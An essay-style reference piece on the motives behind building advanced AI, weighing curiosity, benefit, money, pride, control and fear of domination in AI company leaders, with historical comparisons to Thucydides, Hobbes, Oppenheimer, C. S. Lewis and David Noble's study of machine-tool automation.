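# Why people build advanced AI: control, pride, fear of domination, and whether it matters who rules

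## Motives, stated reasons and how to tell them apart

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People trying to build it usually call the first stage artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond any person. The best-known builders are companies: OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs and which released ChatGPT in 2022; Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, formerly of OpenAI; Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded; and Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Governments are also interested because they increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*).

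People argue about the builders' motives partly because the builders keep warning that their product might end in catastrophe. On 30 November 2026, several of them asked for restraint within hours of each other. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, Amodei proposed mandatory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The Axios reporters thought the companies simply do not trust themselves or each other.

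Commentators had disagreed along similar lines for months. The blogger Scott Alexander calls the stories of a commercial plot plainly false in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). The economist Tyler Cowen agrees that the worry is sincere, but argues in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026) that AI CEOs worry even more about not being the ones to win.

### Four things that get confused

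A motive is what moves someone to act. A stated reason is the justification that person gives to others, which may or may not be the motive. An incentive is a reward or penalty that circumstances attach to an act, whether or not the person cares about it. Acts can also have effects that nobody sought, which observers tend to mistake for somebody's plan.

OpenAI's mission statement is a stated reason, and the company changed it six times in nine years, finally dropping the word "safely" (Gioino 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The 2024 version is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity (Willison 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). Willison remarks drily that the company can now focus on making financial returns. He may be right, but an edit changes the stated reason immediately, and it is hard to know whether what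 anyone at OpenAI wanted changed too.

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, an older statement of OpenAI's strategy, describes a cap on shareholders' returns, which the company adopted so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophic. The cap makes sense only if incentives might lead even people with good aims to pursue whatever is profitable.

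The most obvious unintended effect is a race, in which each side hurries and may cut back on safety because it fears the other will finish first. Alexander recounts that in 2017 Amodei, then an employee at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he feared AI companies would fall into an "arms race" and hoped to get them to cooperate. He now runs one of the leading companies in the race, but that doesn't show he wanted it.

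### Two old lists

Motives can accumulate, and people may continue something for a different reason than they started it. In Book 1 of Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, Sparta's allies urge it in 432 BC to go to war with Athens. The Corinthians complain that the Spartans met every earlier warning by suspecting the speakers of private interest, which is roughly what Sacks suspects of Amodei. Athenian envoys then defend their empire (1.75–76), saying that fear first drove them to expand it and that honour and interest came later. By the time their subjects hated them, they say, giving up the empire no longer looked safe.

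The envoys' list is itself a stated reason, offered to an audience leaning towards war. Fear is a flattering motive to claim in that setting because it excuses their conduct. Honour and interest excuse it much less, so the envoys are probably more believable when they admit to those two.

The other list comes from Thomas Hobbes (1651), in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*. Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining with allies. Equal ability gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so two people become enemies when they want the same thing and cannot both have it. He finds three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (his word for distrust of others' power) makes them attack for safety, and glory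 makes them attack for reputation.

Hobbes argues that diffidence, the fear that others may strike, makes "anticipation" the most reasonable defence. Anticipation means mastering everyone one can until no remaining power is large enough to be a danger. Some people also enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires, so those who would happily live "within modest bounds" must expand as well, or they will not last. A person with no taste for power therefore ends up behaving much like one who loves it, which makes it persistently hard to infer motives from conduct.

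In the two lists, honour corresponds to glory, interest to competition, and fear to diffidence. For people building AI, these motives are pride, the desire for money, and the fear of domination. People are dominated when they are subject to a power that they cannot control and that can interfere in their choices, even if it never does.

The wish for control fits Hobbes's account less well, because he treats mastery over others mostly as a means to gain or safety, and as an end only for those who enjoy "contemplating their own power". Bengio and colleagues list a desire for power among the drivers of superintelligent agent development, separately from profit, national security and the wish to think well of oneself.

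Curiosity and benevolence appear on neither of the old lists. Hobbes was explaining why people quarrel, and two people who want to understand the same thing or cure the same disease have no need to fight over it. Yet Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that curiosity mainly drove AI research until about five years earlier. He recalls that when researchers of that period were asked what AI was for, they would somewhat vaguely list new medicines and new materials.

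People with benevolent motives can still come into conflict if they distrust one another. Cowen, drawing on *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the AI race by the journalist Kevin Roose, says that Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI, and that each sincerely thinks it would be best for the world if his own company won.

### How hard each kind of evidence is to fake

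Nobody can observe a motive directly, so observers have to infer it from what people say and do. A sensible way to rank this evidence is by how much someone with a different motive would have to sacrifice to produce it.

Public statements are the weakest evidence of motive. In Altman (2026), *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive says that power over superintelligence should lie with people at large and not with a few companies, but a man who wanted the power for himself would have every reason to write the same. Statements are more informative when they predate the incentive to make them. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a debate in October 2013 between Amodei, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei had no job in technology. The value of Anthropic's shares therefore can't explain why he worried about superintelligence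 then. The record is good evidence of his belief in the danger but much weaker evidence about why he builds AI, because a person can fear a technology for years and then build it for the glory.

Surveys and interviews are somewhat better evidence. The survey that Alexander cites had 1,580 respondents, all AI researchers and mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, so people with no product to sell are also alarmed. But the figures concern what AI might do, and most of the respondents are not building AGI, so the results reveal little about the motives of those who are.

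A good reporter who has followed the field for years can press developers about their motives and may well catch a liar. Roose, in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, calls Amodei's case for building AI "genuine and sincere" and denies that it is a marketing stunt. But self-deception is harder to catch, and a developer could be honest and still be wrong about his own motives. Bengio and colleagues cite research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions that suit one's interests, and suggest that developers may be blind to the risks because they want to see their decisions as the right thing to do.

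Private records are less likely to be written for show, because their writers did not expect the public to read them. The best example is the emails and notes that litigants have to disclose, and the lawsuit over OpenAI's founding has made many of these public. They can still mislead, because people also perform for colleagues and opposing lawyers choose which passages to quote.

Recollections of private meetings are weaker evidence still. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics, told the *New Yorker* about presenting a plan for a coalition of laboratories that might avert an arms race. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hedley remembers that Brockman kept returning to the question "How do we win?" Hedley was recalling, years later, someone on the other side of an office quarrel. Even if the quotation is exact, a person might ask that question out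 of greed, pride, or a belief that the world would be safer if OpenAI won.

The strongest evidence of people's motives is what they do when it costs them money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions. People do not usually give up that much money to support a marketing story. But both had stopped building AI, so their choices are weaker evidence of why others continue.

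The evidence that those who kept building AI made sacrifices comes largely from the companies themselves. OpenAI says that its pause in training its most capable models in September 2026 hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, and Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much either delay hurt the company. Cowen prefers to look at spending on computing power, which he says was intensifying in September despite the talk of a pause, and he takes it as a sign that the companies want to win. Altman, in *Our principles*, attributes OpenAI's purchases of computing power to a belief in "universal prosperity". The spending shows how strongly the companies want advanced AI, but not whether Cowen or Altman is right about the reason.

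It also matters what someone sacrifices. Cowen observes that Amodei, Altman and Musk already have plenty of money, so giving up more of it would be evidence against greed but almost no evidence about power or pride. Giving up the lead in AI development would be better evidence about those motives.

Motives are usually mixed. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". In the same interview he stresses that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, which safety rules might hold back. A company can have both motives, and Cowen thinks the leaders themselves see their selfish and altruistic aims as closely correlated. But if two motives would lead to the same act, observing that act can't distinguish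 them, so one has to look for a case where they would lead to different acts.

### The substitution test

One way to tell motives apart is to ask whether the builder would be content if someone else, equally careful, built it first. We devised this question for this reference and call it the substitution test. We expect people with different motives to answer it as follows.

| Motive | Content if an equally careful rival is first? | What might change the answer |
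|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Yes | Doubt that the rival would share the benefits |
| Curiosity | Mostly | Secrecy, or a wish to make the discovery oneself |
| Money | No | A share of the profits |
| Control | No | A decisive say over how the rival uses the AI |
| Pride | No | Credit for the achievement |
| Fear of domination | Only if the builder trusts the rival or someone can check it | A hostile or unchecked rival |
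| Wish to see AI replace humanity | Yes, careful or not | A rival who keeps the AI subordinate |

Builders motivated by money, control or pride all answer "no", so the right-hand column is needed to tell them apart. A disappointed builder who wanted money should feel better if offered a large shareholding without authority, and one motivated by pride might feel better if offered a place in the history books without authority. A builder who wanted control will accept neither offer.

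Builders who cite fear as their motive may fear accidents or fear living under a rival. A careful rival's AI will probably not run amok, which is enough to reassure builders who fear accidents but not those who fear the rival's rule.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve safe and beneficial AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close first, OpenAI promises to stop competing and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Taken at face value, this promise suggests a benevolent motive. In his principles of April 2026, Altman mentions only periods of collaboration with other AGI efforts and does not repeat the promise to help a rival finish. The text is short, so the omission may mean little, but the missing promise is the one that would have been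 hard to keep.

The main trouble with the test is the phrase "equally careful". Hobbes noticed that people will admit that many others are wittier or more learned, yet "will hardly believe there be many so wise as themselves", because they see their own wit close up and everyone else's from a distance. AI companies likewise know their own precautions in detail and their rivals' mostly by report. OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. So a benevolent builder and a proud one can both sincerely say that they would gladly stand aside if anyone else were careful enough. According to Cowen, Amodei, Altman and Musk all think something like this about one another. Each could be right that the others are not careful enough, even though they cannot all be the most trustworthy.

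One way to test a builder's stated motive is to ask what evidence would convince them that a rival is careful. A builder who sincerely hopes to find an equal should welcome an outside measure, whereas one who needs to be first will keep finding new faults in the rival. The leading companies have endorsed outside measures on paper. Amodei wants independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the essay behind Altman and Brockman's proposal, calls for shared safety standards and rejects a race with a "sole winner", a phrase quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. If an auditor found two laboratories equally careful, a builder who kept hurrying could no longer blame the other's carelessness and would have to give another reason. But according to Ya Libnan, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement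 eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, so no builder has yet had to give one.

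## Curiosity, benefit and money

Most people who build advanced AI say they are motivated by a mixture of curiosity and a wish to do good, while many of their critics suspect the motive is money. If these ordinary motives explain everything the builders do, there is no need to look for darker ones.

### Curiosity

Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades developing the neural networks behind today's AI, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Raffi Khatchadourian reported the exchange in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), his New Yorker profile of Bostrom.

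He was echoing J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the first atomic bombs were made. In April 1954 a US government board deciding whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance questioned him closely about the hydrogen bomb (the testimony is in Polenberg's edition of the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). In October 1949 a committee he chaired had advised against an all-out effort to build the bomb. In 1951 Edward Teller found a much better way to make one. Oppenheimer told the board that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it, and argue about its use only once they have succeeded. He said the same had happened with the atomic bomb. Three days later he called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that people could reasonably oppose, but said the 1951 design was too sweet to argue with.

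Oppenheimer was mainly defending his record on the hydrogen bomb when he made the remark, though people often quote it as a confession about the atomic bomb. Some people had accused him of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, so it helped him to say that his view changed once the design was good. We should probably discount the remark a little for that reason.

His colleague Hans Bethe told the board a similar story with a different motive. Bethe turned down Teller's invitation to join the project in 1949 but joined in 1950, after the Korean War broke out, mainly because he hoped to prove the bomb was impossible. Once Teller's idea had made it look possible, Bethe thought the United States should have it "first and as soon as possible". He admired the idea as much as anyone, but he presumably wanted to hurry because he thought the Soviet Union could build the bomb too.

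The wartime bomb project shows the difference between curiosity and haste even more clearly. Oppenheimer testified that Los Alamos never tried harder to speed up than after Germany surrendered, because the scientists wanted the bomb ready before the war ended. He had also suggested design changes that would use the nuclear material more efficiently, but General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, refused them because they would cause a delay. A physicist moved only by curiosity would surely have taken the extra time to build the better design.

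Hinton was in no hurry either. In 2015 he expected AI no sooner than 2070, when he would have been over 120, so he can't have been counting on seeing the result. Curiosity does produce some haste, since scientists like to make discoveries themselves and within their lifetimes, but it gives people little reason to launch a product before a competitor does. It may better explain where people work, because anyone who wants to study the most capable models needs access to the few companies that can afford to train them, and OpenAI warned in its 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less of its research.

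The appeal of discovery did not keep Hinton at Google until the work was finished. He resigned in 2023 and became a public authority on the threats from AI, according to The New Yorker's *Are We Doomed* (2024). When someone asked him how well safeguards would work, his advice was "to be seventy-six".

It is hard to say how many researchers would give Hinton's answer, because the polls that commentators usually cite asked about other things. Bostrom's poll asked when human-level AI would arrive, and the survey of 1,580 researchers that Scott Alexander cites asked how dangerous AI might be. Anthony Aguirre, a well-placed observer, recalls that curiosity drove the field until about 2020, but that is one person's impression. Good data would require an anonymous survey that included staff at the leading companies and asked whether they would mind someone else finishing first. Without such data,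 the case for curiosity rests on what a few unusually candid people have said.

### The case from benefit

Demis Hassabis summed up the argument from AI's benefits at the same conference: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, use it to solve everything else." He thought that climate change, disease and poverty might involve systems too complex for even the best human experts, and he hoped to build artificial scientists that could help. Dario Amodei made a more detailed case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, suggesting that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Sam Altman wrote in April 2026 that what people will do with AI will dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electricity.

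Altman's latest statement is an essay he and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a passage in which they say that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases, and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore also mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers. The scientific benefit is therefore no longer just a hope, but a mathematical proof is still a long way from a cure, which has to work in patients.

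The strongest version of the case uses expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose building advanced AI has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, which would destroy something worth *L*, and otherwise brings benefits worth *B*. Building it is better than never building it if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. If the risk is 10%, the benefits need only be worth more than a ninth of what a catastrophe would destroy. Someone who expects AI to end most disease and poverty will think this condition is easily met. On this view, refusing to build is also a gamble, because people would die of diseases that AI would have cured.

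But the builders can also wait and make the technology safer first. Suppose a year's delay loses benefits worth *b* and reduces the probability of catastrophe by *d*. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, the delay is worthwhile when *d* × *L* is greater than *b*. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could save half of them, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, whereas a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about 8 billion. The delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, such as from 10% to 9.6%. This counts only people alive today, and including future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger. The argument fails if nobody uses the delay to make AI safer, because then *d* is zero and the 30 million people would die without any reduction in risk.

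Neither calculation depends on who builds the AI. A cure is worth the same to a patient whichever company discovers it. The expected benefits are therefore a reason to build AI carefully, but they are a reason to build it first only on the further assumption that the likely alternative is a worse builder. In 2015 Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, seemed to want AI built carefully without needing to build it himself. He told The New Yorker that he and his colleagues were happy that DeepMind was among the companies most likely to succeed, because its people recognised that there were problems.

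*Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's book, questions whether benefits such as new medicines and materials require AGI or could come from more specialised AI. Hassabis's point about complexity is a partial answer, but it is an argument for capable scientific tools, and a tool that designs drugs need not also be able to run a company.

The builders now accept much of the objection. Hassabis and Altman both supported Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down the most powerful models, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). On 30 November Altman wrote that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more". The same day Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying its next model mainly to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and to protect its weights (the files that contain the trained model) from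 theft.

Amodei also promised that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), he admits that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses for the industry. The wish to benefit humanity explains why he wants 60 days but not why he settles for 14. The gap of at least 46 days roughly measures how much competition matters to him, although he may sincerely think humanity would be worse off if Anthropic fell behind.

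### OpenAI's promise to step aside

If people wanted only the benefits, they would be willing to help a careful rival finish. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival that comes close to AGI first. This would typically happen once the rival has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, with the details agreed case by case. OpenAI says it made this commitment because it is concerned that the late stages of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

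On paper, this promise is the benevolent answer to the substitution test. But the Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or name an outside judge, so OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies. OpenAI also never has to help a rival finish as long as it stays ahead. Elsewhere in the Charter, it says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, two months after Altman left the promise out of his new principles. Euronews (2026) took the new principles to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The promise may still formally bind OpenAI, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

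There seems to be no reported case of OpenAI acting on the promise. The nearest thing is its cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that the work had been going on for several weeks when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revealed it in September 2026. Lehane gave no details, and there is no sign that any of the three companies stopped competing. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like push towards ever more powerful models.

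Dropping the promise has a charitable explanation. In the same month as his principles, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is for nobody to have the ring. If he believes this, he has a good reason not to help any single company finish building AGI, however careful it is. This explanation would also fit OpenAI's later rejection of a race with a sole winner. The same reasoning applies equally to OpenAI's own lead.

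OpenAI now makes a different promise, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI says it would not build superintelligence if the only way to do so were to give up human control of the future. Keeping this promise would be a much greater sacrifice than helping a rival. But the promise concerns how superintelligence is built, not who builds it, so a company could make it sincerely and still be determined to build superintelligence first.

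### Money

Money explains the wish to be first much more easily. Aguirre argues that AGI's commercial value lies in replacing workers entirely, whereas ordinary AI mostly helps them do their jobs. Wages are a large share of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, so replacing even a fraction of workers could bring in trillions in annual revenue. He also says most companies avoid discussing this in public. Amodei is at least a partial exception, since he has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

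OpenAI's history shows how money can change a company's behaviour even if its founders want something else. The founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to pay for computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, in return for a share of profits capped at 100 times its investment, or $100 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). OpenAI had adopted the cap to protect itself from a dangerous incentive, but later investors wanted no limit. Their $6.6 billion investment in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without caps on profits. California's and Delaware's attorneys general agreed to the conversion in October 2025, and SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later.

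The change also made some of the founders very rich. Brockman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had agreed with the original aim of benefiting humanity without any need for financial returns. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, he also acknowledged that his stake may now be worth more than $20 billion, and perhaps closer to $30 billion. Money probably doesn't explain why he began, since starting a nonprofit is a poor way to get rich, but it could well be part of why he continues.

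Altman told US senators in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. His lack of shares suggests that he wasn't motivated by greed, but he could still have been drawn to power or prestige.

Companies have also turned down money. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company tried to restrict uses of its AI, including mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its rivals accepted the terms it had rejected. A company interested only in revenue would probably have signed. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill with customers and staff, but publicity would be an odd main reason to refuse the Pentagon.

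Such restraint does not always last. DeepMind's founders reportedly sold the company to Google for half a billion dollars on condition that nobody would use its work for espionage or defence. Axios reports that Google has now agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models, which DeepMind develops, for "any lawful government purpose". The founders may have been sincere about the original condition, but they no longer owned the company when Google made this agreement.

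### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics also suspect that money is behind the builders' warnings of catastrophe. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and investors like powerful products. The fullest reply is *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the executives' motives are a little evidence about how far to trust them but almost none about how a superintelligent machine would behave, so the danger could be real even if talking about it were profitable.

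Like Alexander, they point out that the warnings are older than the companies. They say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also note that executives often play down the danger. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, they say, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but left out the threat to humanity's existence. If the warning were a sales pitch, he would probably have repeated it to Congress.

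All this seems right but incomplete. Outsiders depend on the companies for much of what they know about unreleased models, so the executives' honesty matters more than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, at least for claims about what a particular system did in testing.

Their reply also does not answer a different version of the charge. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, is skeptical of the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety and of their good faith. As InfoCom reports, he argues that these calls could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. This could be true even if the danger is real, so one has to look at each proposal separately. Amodei's 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leader and give followers time to catch up, the opposite of what Gomez fears. Compulsory audits fit his theory better, because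 a fixed cost is a greater burden for a small company.

An agreement among the leading companies to slow down raises a similar worry. Lawyers have warned that it might count as restricting output under US competition law. Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thinks none is needed. Gomez's suspicion is reasonable, though he runs a smaller competitor and has his own financial interest in light rules.

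## The desire for control

People who already have more money than they can spend may still want control, which is the ability to make things or people do as one decides. A person may want any of four kinds. Control over nature means being able to cure a disease or dam a river. Control over work means deciding how others do a job and how fast. Control over other people means getting them to obey, or changing what they want so that they never need orders. Control over one's own fate, the most modest of the four, means that nobody else can decide how one's life goes.

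Only control over people sounds sinister, but other kinds of control tend to lead to it. A landowner who dams a river to water his own fields can now decide whether the farmers downstream have water. A factory owner who wants steady output has to make the workers keep to his pace. Someone who only wants to be safe may conclude, like Hobbes's frightened men, that he must master everyone who could threaten him. Elon Musk's bid for control of OpenAI, for instance, could have come from a wish to rule or from a fear of being ruled. So ending up with power over others is poor evidence that someone set out to get it.

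### Lewis on power over nature

The literary scholar C. S. Lewis thought the first of these slides was unavoidable. In *The Abolition of Man*, three lectures from 1943 (republished as an e-book by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015), he claimed that power over nature is always a power of some people over others, however well they behave. He was not complaining that bad people misuse science, which he called a commonplace. His argument in the third lecture goes roughly as follows.

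1. People who fly in an aeroplane or listen to the radio do not have the power themselves. Those who make, sell or license these things have it, and they can refuse.
2. The same people are also potential targets, because aeroplanes drop bombs and radios broadcast propaganda.
3. Public ownership only moves the power to a majority or a government. Without a world state, it also leaves one nation with power over others.
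4. Long-lasting powers reach people who are not yet born. Through contraception and selective breeding, for example, the living can decide who will exist and what they will be like.
5. If one generation learned to shape its descendants completely, all later generations would be its subjects. A few hundred people within that generation would in practice decide for billions.
6. Teachers used to hand on values that bound the teachers too. The new "Conditioners" would manufacture values, so no value could tell them which ones to manufacture.
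7. The Conditioners would have only their impulses left, which come from such things as heredity, digestion and the weather. Nature would therefore rule the Conditioners and, through them, everyone else.

Vaccines are a hard case for the first five steps. They fit at the start, since a manufacturer can refuse to sell a vaccine and a government can force people to have it. But a vaccinated person keeps the immunity, and no manufacturer can take it away. Later generations have benefited even more from the end of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. They don't need the vaccine or anyone's permission to go without it, and it is hard to see how eradication put them under anyone's power. Lewis could reply that an American and a Russian laboratory still keep the virus, and that most people born since have no immunity to it. That is a real power over them, but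 it seems minor compared with ending a disease that killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century.

Lewis's argument doesn't apply to vaccines, because the supplier can't take the benefit back and the benefit doesn't change what people want. Advanced AI may differ in both respects. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer at any time, although a company that publishes the model's weights gives up most of that control. An AI that teaches children or advises millions of adults could also change what they want, which would make it much more like Lewis's Conditioners than any vaccine is.

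Steps 6 and 7 are weaker. Lewis assumes that people who know how to produce a sense of duty can no longer be moved by their own. But a mother who learns which hormones make parents love their children does not stop loving hers. Lewis answers that Conditioners who still feel bound by duty have not completed the conquest of human nature. This saves the argument by limiting it to rulers who have given up every value. Much of his evidence that such rulers are coming is the way people talked in the 1940s, when they had begun to say "liquidate" for "kill".

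None of the first five steps requires anyone to want power over other people. A doctor who wants only to cure the sick could take every one of them. An argument about motives needs a further premise, and Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno supply one in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947). They argue that people who learn to see nature purely as material to master come to see other people the same way. Lewis similarly describes magic and applied science as twins, both born of a wish to bend reality to human desires, but he concedes that the founders of modern science usually loved truth more than power. Most engineers also seem to control nature without wanting to control other people, so the premise describes a temptation at best.

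### Control over work

Factories offer better evidence about motives, because managers sometimes choose between two machines that do much the same job. In *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), the historian David Noble studied such a choice in American metalworking after the Second World War. Engineers had found two ways to automate machine tools such as lathes. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then followed the tape to make copies. With numerical control, programmers in an office worked out the cuts from a drawing and wrote them on the tape as numbers, so management no longer needed a machinist to prepare the tape.

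Engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated record-playback in 1947. It was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, about the same as comparable machines on sale. But nobody bought it, and around 1950 the company moved Lowell Holmes, who had set up the project, to other work.

Noble thinks the main obstacle to record-playback was that managers wanted to take control from the machinists. In 1946 General Electric's workers went on strike, closed all its plants and won a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. Lemuel Boulware, the new vice-president who became known for the company's tough bargaining, reportedly told managers that employees thought they were "in the driver's seat" and that this must never happen again. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at the company, later recalled that the objection to record-playback was that the machinist would still set the speeds,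 the number of cuts and the output. His colleague John Dutcher remembered Bethlehem Steel asking for an automatic grinding machine because its operators would finish only so many rolls a day, whatever management wanted.

Noble also cites Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, who studied automatic machines in Britain in 1968. Machinists had kept control of the process, and their old pay scale, only where they still programmed the machines by recording or by other manual methods, so the choice of machine did affect who was in charge.

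The rival explanation is that numerical control was the better product. Noble himself reports many complaints about record-playback. It copied any error in the template and added mechanical errors during both recording and playback. It had about 200 electronic tubes, which some visitors thought too complex for a factory. It could not make shapes beyond a machinist's skill, such as those that need movement along five axes at once, and the Air Force was beginning to want these. Noble replies that more time and money would have solved many of the problems, and that over 90% of metalworking was within a machinist's abilities anyway. He may well be right, but a company with no desire for control could still abandon a product that was unfinished and had no customers.

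Small firms also fit Noble's theory poorly. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a tooling company in Michigan, wrote that 90% of the firms in his trade had fewer than fifty employees. He said they liked numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that he had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, doubted that small firms were the main users, citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment. But these plants also had 60% of all machine tools. If managers had bought numerically controlled machines mainly to win their struggle with labour, one would expect large plants to have had a higher share of them than of machine tools in general. However, the survey came more than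 thirty years after General Electric gave up on record-playback, so it is weak evidence of why the first customers chose as they did.

Later evidence shows that the machines had economic benefits. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that industries more exposed to computerised machine tools between 1970 and 2010 raised their labour productivity and cut production jobs. Union members were largely safe from these cuts, so the machines did little to help employers against them, at least where jobs were concerned. We can't tell whether record-playback would have had similar benefits.

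Bryn Jones (2010), in *Numerical control, work organisation and societal institutions*, doubts that plant managers choose between grand systems for controlling work. Noble meant his book as a contribution to the labour movement, and he says MIT fired him for it. According to the Society for the History of Technology, the book's reception was sharply polarised.

The two explanations are also hard to separate because a manager who controls the pace of work can usually get more output for the same wages. Showing that managers wanted control for its own sake would require a case where they knowingly paid extra for it. Noble comes close to such a case, because his engineers thought record-playback was ideal for small and medium batches. But General Electric's system never sold, so there are no production costs to compare. Noble has good evidence that managers wanted control over work, but much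 weaker evidence that they would have sacrificed profit to get it. The same doubt applies to companies that hope to replace employees with AI, because an AI that never strikes or slows down is attractive even to an employer who cares only about money.

Matteo Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023) traces AI to the supervision of labour. He argues that its design derives from the organisation of factories and the surveillance of how groups of people behave, whereas most histories present AI as an attempt to imitate the mind or the brain. When an employer divides a job into simple steps, a machine can take over the steps, and it can also measure the people who still do them. Pasquinelli finds this pattern in the calculating engines of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English inventor. Babbage knew of a French project that had produced mathematical tables by dividing the sums among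 dozens of people who only added and subtracted, and he designed a machine that could do their work. Pasquinelli describes the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957, as an attempt to automate the labour of perception. He considers modern AI the most advanced form of this automation of labour.

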